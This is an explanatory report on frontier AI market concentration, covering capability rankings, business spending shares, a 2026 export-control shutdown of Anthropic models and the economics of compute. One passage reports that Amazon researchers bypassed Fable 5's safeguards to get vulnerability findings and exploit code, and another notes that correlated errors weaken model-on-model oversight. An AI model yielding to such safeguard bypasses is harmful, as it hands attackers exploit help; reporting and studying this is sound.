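# Can voluntary coordination keep frontier AI from ending up with a single provider?

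## What counts as a frontier AI provider, and how many are left?

A frontier AI provider is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time and sells access to them. In December 2026 three companies clearly fit: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the ChatGPT assistant; and Google, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. A handful of others in the United States and China follow some months behind, and the number of providers depends on what one counts. The group is small because frontier models cost a great deal to build, and it could shrink further, even to a single company that everyone else depends on. Governments could try to prevent that by law. Buyers, users and developers could also try to prevent it through their choices about whom to pay, what to build on and whom to criticise in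 public. Nobody knows yet whether this voluntary approach works for AI.

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses, such as drafting contracts, writing software and answering customer complaints. A frontier model is a foundation model that ranks at or near the top at a given date. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it ranked first of the 147 models that the research group Epoch AI was tracking. A later version of Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page lists it as tied for 59th of 248. A company must therefore keep training new models to remain a frontier provider.

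Frontier models sit in the middle of a chain of markets that starts with chips. Cloud companies put the chips into data centres and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train their models and run them for customers. The chain ends with applications, such as a coding assistant or a tool that reviews contracts. The chip and cloud markets were already very concentrated in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* that Nvidia had 90% of that year's market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and that the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market.

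Some companies work in several layers. Google, for example, has its own chips, cloud, models and applications. A cloud company that only resells access to someone else's model isn't a provider in the sense used above. If ten companies resell the same model, their customers still have only one provider, and if that provider withdraws the model, none of the ten can sell it.

### What voluntary coordination covers

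Voluntary coordination is joint or parallel action that buyers, users, developers or public agencies take without being legally required to. Parallel action needs no signed agreement. For example, it includes a thousand companies each keeping a second model provider on contract because their engineers now consider this normal good practice.

That example is a norm, meaning a shared expectation about what a competent or responsible organisation does, with embarrassment as the main penalty for ignoring it. Procurement choices are more concrete, such as splitting spending between suppliers, writing a contract that is easy to leave, or paying somewhat more to keep a weaker supplier in business. Public pressure comes from outside, through campaigns, boycotts, open letters and press coverage aimed at a provider or its large customers. The three overlap, since a campaign may create a norm, which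 may then be written into purchasing rules.

Voluntary coordination is mostly easy to distinguish from legal compulsion. Statutes, court orders and conditions that regulators attach to mergers are compulsion. A government agency acts voluntarily when it chooses its own suppliers, as any customer might, but not when it tells others whom to buy from. Promises that companies make because they otherwise expect a law are harder to classify. They still count as voluntary, though some of what they achieve is due to the threat of legislation.

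Competition law also limits voluntary agreements. Rival providers who divided up customers or kept prices high would be running a cartel, even if their aim was to keep everyone in business. The law on milder cooperation is less clear, at least in the United States. The federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, issued guidelines on it in April 2000 and withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), they opened a public inquiry into replacement guidelines, with questions on topics including information sharing and joint licensing. Customers who independently decide to spread their spending across providers face less legal risk than providers who meet to plan the structure of their own market.

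### Who has the most capable model

The usual measure of capability is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Single benchmarks go out of date quickly, so Epoch AI combines the results of many into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its 11 November 2026 newsletter, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out within days and roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) treats the two as joint leaders of the index.

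Google is a little behind Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both at 169, and called this the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Google has since released two more versions, Carbon and Neon. Carbon ranked first in late October on a second composite scale, the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*). Two weeks later Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). By 18 November Neon was third with 61, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

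Three companies are at or near the top, but the count depends on how close a company must be to qualify. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven points is roughly half a year of progress. In its data to mid-August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, and six companies had a model within seven points of it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes Grok. Meta and DeepSeek fell short by about a third of a point. Halving the range left only Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google was outside that range until its October release. The OECD uses a more generous measure, counting developers that offer the best quality at any given price, so a cheap model of middling ability can qualify. It finds that their number rose from two to eight over three years.

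There seem to be three frontier providers, with about five more close behind. Small gaps in score are not very reliable, because scores change from one version of the ECI to the next. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166, while Mantell and Stewart give it 169. The ranking also depends on the task. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came top on their set of 206 professional tasks across eleven fields but was bad at software engineering.

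The lead has also moved around a lot. The table combines Epoch's list of record-setting models with its later updates.

| Lead begins | Company | Model | How long the company kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 7 months |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 months |
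| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | until autumn |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | shared with Claude Opus 5.5 by 23 October |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | roughly tied by 17 November |

That makes seven changes in under twenty months. The June one is doubtful, because the scores of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro differed by less than a point and another Epoch AI dataset reverses their order. The lead was also less contested than the count suggests. OpenAI held it for thirteen of the first fourteen or so months, largely by replacing its own best model before anyone else could. The same three companies have set every record since GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all come close at times but have never led.

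### Whom businesses pay

Revenue is spread less evenly across providers than capability is. Although capability determines what buyers can choose from, revenue has more influence on who can afford to train the next model.

One source is Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and expense software and can see which AI companies its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. A year earlier, 35.8% paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Both shares grew over the year, Anthropic's roughly threefold, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026.

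These percentages are not market shares. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both OpenAI and Anthropic (44.8 plus 40.6, minus 56.8). The sample is also skewed because it includes only Ramp's US customers, more than 85,000 businesses. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that any positive payment during the month counts as adoption, so a firm that spends $20 counts as much as one that spends $20 million. This is a serious limitation because, by Kharazian's figures, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Axios, for its *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, that the company's large corporate deals don't go through credit cards. Ramp's data also includes invoices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, but only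 those that customers pay through Ramp.

The most recent figures on shares of spending come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026). They cover what businesses spend on model APIs, which let a company's own software send requests to a model for a fee. Anthropic received 55% of that spending in 2026, up from 40% in 2025. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

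Economists often squeeze such a list into a single number with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The recipe is to square each company's share in percent and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The squaring gives large firms extra weight, which is the point, since one firm with half the market is more worrying than five firms with a tenth each. For Menlo's figures:

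- 2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770
- 2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

Both results are minimums because they exclude all other companies, which received 12% of spending in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Even if one company had received that entire remainder, the totals would be only 2,914 and 4,092, so concentration rose by at least 1,150 points within a year. Dividing 10,000 by an HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. By that measure, the market went from about three and a half providers to about two and a half.

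US antitrust enforcers use the 2023 merger guidelines, which the second Trump administration decided to keep, according to The Global Legal Post. Under those guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. The HHI for API spending was about 50% above that threshold in 2025 and is now more than twice the threshold. But the guidelines cover mergers, and the HHI rose because Anthropic sold more, not because any of these companies merged. US law lets a company win a market with a product customers prefer, so a market can in principle move a long way towards one supplier without any merger for enforcers to block. That gap is a large part of why people consider voluntary measures.

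Menlo's figures may be biased, because the firm has invested in Anthropic over several rounds, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave OpenAI about 56% of what large companies spend on models, with Anthropic and Google gaining. That survey polled 100 executives, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each firm's survey puts the company it has invested in first. Timing explains some of the difference, since a16z ran its survey before most of Anthropic's growth in 2026, but not all of it, because Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) already had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, by 32% to 25% of business usage.

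The HHI depends only on the sizes of the market shares, not on which companies hold them. On a16z's figures, OpenAI's 56% share alone contributes 3,136 points, again far above 1,800. The two surveys show different leaders, but both show a highly concentrated market. The evidence that concentration rose sharply in 2026 is weaker, because it comes only from Menlo.

A provider's share can also fall without its income falling. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI deployment, a wider category than APIs, grew 5.4-fold in a year to $177 billion. If API spending grew at the same pace, Google's 9% in 2026 would be worth more than twice its 21% in 2025. To stay at the frontier, a provider has to be able to pay for its next model, and a small share of a fast-growing market may be enough for that, at least while the growth lasts.

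### Whom consumers use

The order is different again among the general public. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). According to the trade site PPC Land, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so both companies' user numbers have grown by about half in a year.

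The two numbers are not comparable because OpenAI reports weekly users and Gemini's figure is monthly. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one. OpenAI's monthly figure must therefore be higher than 1.2 billion, and its lead over Gemini is probably larger than the gap between the reported numbers. Many people also use both, and a user who pays nothing counts the same as a subscriber, so it makes no sense to calculate an HHI from these counts.

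Still, companies rank differently with consumers than with businesses. Google looks like a distant third in Menlo's data but is a strong second with the public. Anthropic leads among Ramp's businesses and in Menlo's survey, but Axios described OpenAI as a giant consumer brand. A company that is losing in one market can rely on revenue from another, so a bad year with one type of customer is less likely to force it out.

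### A temporary leader and a sole supplier

A company can lead in frontier AI without becoming the sole supplier. A leader has the best model, or the most customers, at some date, while a sole supplier's customers can't get the same level of capability anywhere else. A leader becomes a sole supplier if the market tips, meaning that the leader's advantages start to reinforce themselves and rivals fall away. Frequent changes at the top are decent evidence that the market hadn't tipped by November 2026, but much weaker evidence that it won't tip later.

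The industry probably came closest to having a single provider in 2023. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release, longer than any model since. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The best rival model released in 2023 scored about five points lower than GPT-4, which was most of a year's progress at the slower pace of that time. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had half the business market at the end of 2023 and a quarter eighteen months later. Its long lead and dominant share did not make it the only provider, and no law or campaign was needed to reverse them, because rivals trained better models and customers switched.

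There are some reasons to expect this to continue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the top models are getting closer in performance and that the gap between US and Chinese models has almost closed. New challengers are also still appearing. SpaceXAI gained 2.2 percentage points among Ramp's businesses in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race. The OECD agrees that leadership in models is highly contested, but expects the risks to competition to intensify. A few companies control the key inputs, and models that help to improve themselves could turn a short lead into a lasting one.

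Model rankings can also be slow to show that a provider is dropping out. Meta's models were within about half a year of the frontier in August 2026. Menlo put Meta's share of business usage at 9% in mid-2025, and in its 2026 figures Meta and all the other companies outside the top three together had only 5% of API spending. The Chinese companies are in a similar position. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Meta can pay for training with its advertising income, but a company without similar funding could lose its customers and then fall behind the frontier a year or two later. The capability index would show the loss only once the company stopped releasing competitive models.

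## What is at stake if only one provider remains?

A sole supplier of frontier models could charge more and improve its models more slowly, because its customers would have no comparable alternative. Any fault in its service would affect everyone who needed a frontier model at once. A government could control access to frontier AI by giving orders to one company. The company would also have great power over businesses and public services that couldn't run without it. Some of these harms have already occurred on a smaller scale with three providers in business.

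### Price, quality and power over customers

In July 2026, a million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $4.40 from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). Cheap models like these limit what a frontier provider can charge for tasks the cheap models also do well, but for tasks that only a frontier model can do, the main limit on price is competition from another frontier provider.

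Prices would probably still fall under a monopoly, but by less than under competition. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $40 for a million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, and a monopolist with falling costs might have made part of that cut. In the simplest textbook model, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist charges (a + c)/2, where a is the price at which nobody buys and c is the cost of supplying one more unit. If c falls by $10, the monopolist cuts its price by only $5. Intense competition keeps the price close to c, so customers get nearly the whole $10.

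A monopolist also has less reason to release a better model, because many of the new model's sales would only replace sales of the old one. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Customers would also lose variety. They can now use one company's model for software engineering and another's for mathematics.

A provider can also refuse to supply a customer, which matters most when the customer is a competitor. In 2026 OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from Cursor, a coding tool that works closely with SpaceX, the company behind the rival Grok models. Anthropic kept Claude available there, which IDC (2026) believes reduced the impact. If OpenAI had been the only frontier provider, Cursor would have had to offer its users worse models.

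Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that AI companies expect the winner to take most of the market, and that this could put trillions of dollars and a lot of bargaining power in very few hands. They consider that incompatible with democratic principles. They propose software that sends each query to whichever of many models suits it best. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company with a commercial interest in such software. Routing makes it easier to use many models, but somebody still has to pay to train them.

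### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees.

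The order took this form because export controls also apply inside the United States. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreigner access to a controlled product there counts as exporting it to that person's home country and needs a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, Americans included. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

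The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that the government had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables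 Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment.

Customers still had good alternatives. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and the order didn't apply to OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored within a point of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, so customers who switched would have lost little capability for many tasks. Switching took work, though. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called the two models, and to check contracts, data rules and validation procedures before sending the work elsewhere.

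The evidence on where customers went is thin. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the company Corridor, said that firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between hundreds of models. That was more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than US models processed.

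The shutdown probably added to that growth but didn't cause all of it, since US companies were already moving to Chinese models. According to Quartz (2026), those on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February. In mid-June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was cheap and unusually good. Coinbase, one of the best-known companies to switch, cited cost as its reason.

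Allied governments responded quickly. Gillies (2026) reports in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks* that Carney blamed "overreliance on certain models" and urged countries to diversify. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. In Britain, the MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

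Their plans for addressing it were more modest. The Commission had proposed a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, but only around 10% of cloud contracts would carry its strong European standard, according to Fortune (2026). Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, as Gordon (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. That would protect Japan if Anthropic had further problems, but the US government could restrict OpenAI's models too.

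On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research.

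The order removed one of the best models for less than three weeks, at a time when there were three providers. If there had been only one, the same order would have left no frontier models available. A government might hesitate to do that to its own economy, so a sole provider could be harder to switch off completely. It would still be an easy target for quieter demands, since officials would have only one company to persuade and its customers would have no other provider to switch to.

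### Do several providers fail independently?

A second provider is useful in an emergency only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Suppose that two services are each down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%, which is less than an hour a year. If the outages are correlated, the formula has a second term:

P(both down) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

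Here p is each service's chance of being down, and ρ is the correlation, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together).

| Correlation (ρ) | Share of time both are down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 44 |
| 1 | 1% | 88 |

If two services are each down 1% of the time, even a correlation of 0.1 between their outages makes a double outage about eleven times as common as it would be if they failed independently. A shared cloud could easily push the correlation higher. If both services run in the same data centres, and faults there cause half of each one's downtime, both will be down about 0.5% of the time. Adding the second provider would then only halve the customer's hours without service.

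Other links are harder to quantify. When a large provider fails, its customers all try to move to the remaining ones, which may not have enough spare computing power. Providers can also share a flaw. If Anthropic's tests are right, the behaviour that led to the June order also appeared in its competitors' models, and the company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government could have sent such letters to three companies that Friday. Carney, a former central banker, compared the situation with the linked banks of 2008 (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

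Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

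This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. A hospital might ask two models the same question and call in a doctor only when they disagree. At the 60% rate, this check would miss six in ten cases where both are wrong. Asking one model to grade another has a similar weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes become more alike as models get more capable.

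The similarity extends to questions with no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

Two likely causes are similar training data and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. If they are right, some of the fallbacks that customers chose in June are less independent than they look. A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first can still keep a service running through an outage and give the customer bargaining power, but it is much less useful for checking the first model's answers.

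### The case for a single project

Some people think that fewer developers would be safer, mainly because a company that fears losing a race may skip safety work to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less safety work it did, the more likely a disaster is. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Letting the teams know how capable their rivals are can also increase it.

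The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, but so far companies that lost the lead at the frontier have stayed in business. Competition can harm safety even without a final prize. Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told Nikkei Asia that cheap open models could force US companies to cut prices, and that those companies might then neglect safety. Quirke and colleagues also think competition leads companies to rush. They want to make the market less winner-take-all, while supporters of a single project want fewer competitors.

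In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, so OpenAI could always conclude that none does. If OpenAI kept the promise, voluntary coordination would reduce the number of providers.

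Other proposals rely on governments. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with member states banning such work everywhere else. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the US government will have to bring AGI development into a state-led project, because private companies can't protect their models from foreign spies and shouldn't be in charge of something so important to national security.

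The most direct reply is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson. They agree that a merger would end racing between Western companies, but say it could make China race harder. They are also unsure how it would affect security, because a single project would have fewer places to attack but would be a more tempting target. They tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power and remove the checks that rival projects place on one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that rival states would probably not let one country build such a project unopposed, and might sabotage it.

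The June shutdown also bears on the oversight argument. The US government stopped a model within hours of sending one letter, even with three frontier companies competing, so it doesn't seem to need a single project to intervene. Judging the technical evidence well was harder, and reducing the number of companies would not obviously help. Officials would have fewer rival models to test against, and comparisons with rival models were central to Anthropic's case that the flaw was minor.

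Unlike the projects these proposals describe, a company that became the sole provider by winning customers would have no treaty or public mandate behind it. It could also still feel pressure to rush if it feared new competitors.

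## Do the economics of compute favour a single provider?

Computing power ("compute") costs enough to keep the number of frontier providers small, but probably not enough by itself to reduce it to one. Developing a frontier model is expensive however few people use it, and each additional provider repeats that expense. So far, customers and investors have paid for several providers, and rivals have caught up with each leader. The best argument for a lasting lead concerns research more than hardware, because AI models now speed up the development of better ones, which may help the company with the best model stay ahead.

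### What a second provider adds to the bill

Some of a provider's costs are fixed, meaning that they don't depend on how much it sells. Research, experiments and the training of new models are in this group. Each request from a customer then adds a marginal cost, mostly for electricity and time on the chips. If F is the fixed cost and c is the marginal cost, serving q requests costs

C(q) = F + cq

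and the average cost of a request is F/q + c, which falls as q rises. Suppose F is $10 billion a year and c is one cent. A provider that handles a trillion requests a year pays two cents for each, while one that handles ten trillion pays 1.1 cents. The larger company could charge less than its rival's cost and still make money.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. For two firms selling the quantities Q₁ and Q₂, the test is

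C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

With the costs above, the left side is F + c(Q₁ + Q₂) and the right side is 2F + c(Q₁ + Q₂), so one firm is always cheaper by F. But this is true of any product with a fixed cost and a constant marginal cost, including video games, which many companies make. The size of F relative to everything else matters much more than the fact that one firm is cheaper.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion a year to answer users' requests, and more than $13 billion in 2025 revenue. On those figures, a second company that repeated the training and split the customers would raise the industry's costs by 17%, from $6 billion to $7 billion.

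Counting only the training run underestimates the fixed cost, because companies run many experiments before they train the model they release. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and training and serving users. Its cloud bill that year was $16 billion, according to media reports, so each half cost around $8 billion. If a second company matched the research and training half, total costs would rise by 50%, from $16 billion to $24 billion, before counting salaries.

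Customers might still gain from paying for that duplication. A monopolist would avoid the expense but have little reason to pass on the saving, and it could easily set its price more than 50% above its costs.

### How many companies a market can hold

A market can support several firms even if one could serve it more cheaply. Economists often study this with a free-entry model, in which firms enter until one more would lose money. A simple version assumes that customers spend a fixed total, S, and that n identical firms each choose how much to supply, taking the others' supply as given.

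If the firms supply Q units in total, the price is p = S/Q. A firm that sells one more unit receives p for it but also pushes the price down slightly on everything else it sells. With equal firms, the net gain is p(1 − 1/n). Each firm expands until this gain equals the marginal cost, so

p(1 − 1/n) = c, which means (p − c)/p = 1/n

Each firm therefore keeps 1/n of its sales as gross profit. Its sales are S/n, so its gross profit is S/n². Firms enter as long as that covers the fixed cost F, and the number that the market can hold is

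n = √(S/F), rounded down

New firms split the sales and also reduce everyone's margin, so the number of firms grows only with the square root of the market's size. A market must become four times as large to support twice as many firms.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models and each provider has fixed costs of $10 billion a year.

| Providers | Sales of each | Gross margin | Gross profit of each | Profit after fixed costs |
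|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 billion | 50% | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| 3 | $33.3 billion | 33% | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 4 | $25 billion | 25% | $6.25 billion | −$3.75 billion |

The market has room for three providers, since √10 is about 3.2. If spending rose to $400 billion and fixed costs stayed the same, it would have room for six.

Real fixed costs are probably higher than $10 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If, again, half of that goes to research and training, F is about $25 billion. Under the model, n providers then need a market of n² × $25 billion, which is $100 billion for two, $225 billion for three and $400 billion for four. Menlo Ventures' estimate of $177 billion for business spending on AI in 2026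 falls between the first two figures, though it excludes consumer spending and covers much more than models.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Investors pay for much of today's research because they expect larger sales later, and a rival may not have to match OpenAI's budget. Google can also draw on its other businesses. Still, it suggests that three providers with budgets like OpenAI's would need the market to keep growing.

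The result also depends on how hard the firms compete on price. Under Bertrand competition, in which firms sell identical products and undercut one another, the price would fall to c, no firm would recover F, and eventually only one could survive. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought the AI market was close to Bertrand competition in November 2024, when the leading companies' prices barely covered their variable costs. Goldstein and Salib treat fierce competition as evidence against monopoly. It is good evidence that no company had monopoly power at the time, but much weaker evidence about how many companies will last, because a price war can drive the others out.

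Differences between products soften price competition. As Goldstein and Salib point out, customers who prefer different models for different tasks may be willing to pay for more than one. A provider with its own strengths can therefore keep some profit margin even when a rival charges less.

### Fixed costs that rise with the market

The square-root rule takes the fixed cost, F, as given. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this assumption can be badly misleading. In an industry like salt, the technology largely determines what a plant costs, and a larger market has room for more plants. In other industries, companies choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their products more attractive. A larger market makes that spending more worthwhile because the same improvement wins more sales, so the fixed cost rises with the market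 and the number of firms need not rise at all.

The formula shows why. If competition pushes each firm's fixed cost up to some share k of total sales, then F = kS and

n = √(S/kS) = 1/√k

At k = 10%, the market holds three firms whether customers spend $100 billion or $1 trillion.

Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about triple its 2025 bill. Revenue has grown at least as fast, by three to four times a year at OpenAI and about ten times at Anthropic, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Many customers also pay much more for quality, choosing Anthropic's models over DeepSeek's, which cost a small fraction as much. Although the market has grown enormously, the same three companies still set the capability records.

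The economics of compute don't entirely favour a single provider. Some better models are also more expensive to run, so part of the cost of quality grows with use. Better algorithms can replace some of the spending on compute. Customers also have different needs, which leaves room for smaller companies that serve one kind of customer well.

Sutton's argument implies a minimum level of concentration. It is a good reason not to expect dozens of frontier providers even as AI sales grow, but it doesn't imply a monopoly. For three companies to become one, the leader would need an advantage that rivals couldn't match by spending as much.

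### Does a lead reinforce itself?

Data from users could give one provider an advantage. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that the first popular application collects fresh data from its customers, uses it to improve, and so attracts more customers. He added that the average computing cost of a query keeps falling as use grows. With Ganesh Sitaraman, he later called for early regulation, partly because an established monopolist would be better able to resist it. Korinek and Vipra similarly worry that the market could tip towards a dominant firm. They also note economies of scope, meaning that one model can serve many uses, and warn about companies that control several layers of the industry.

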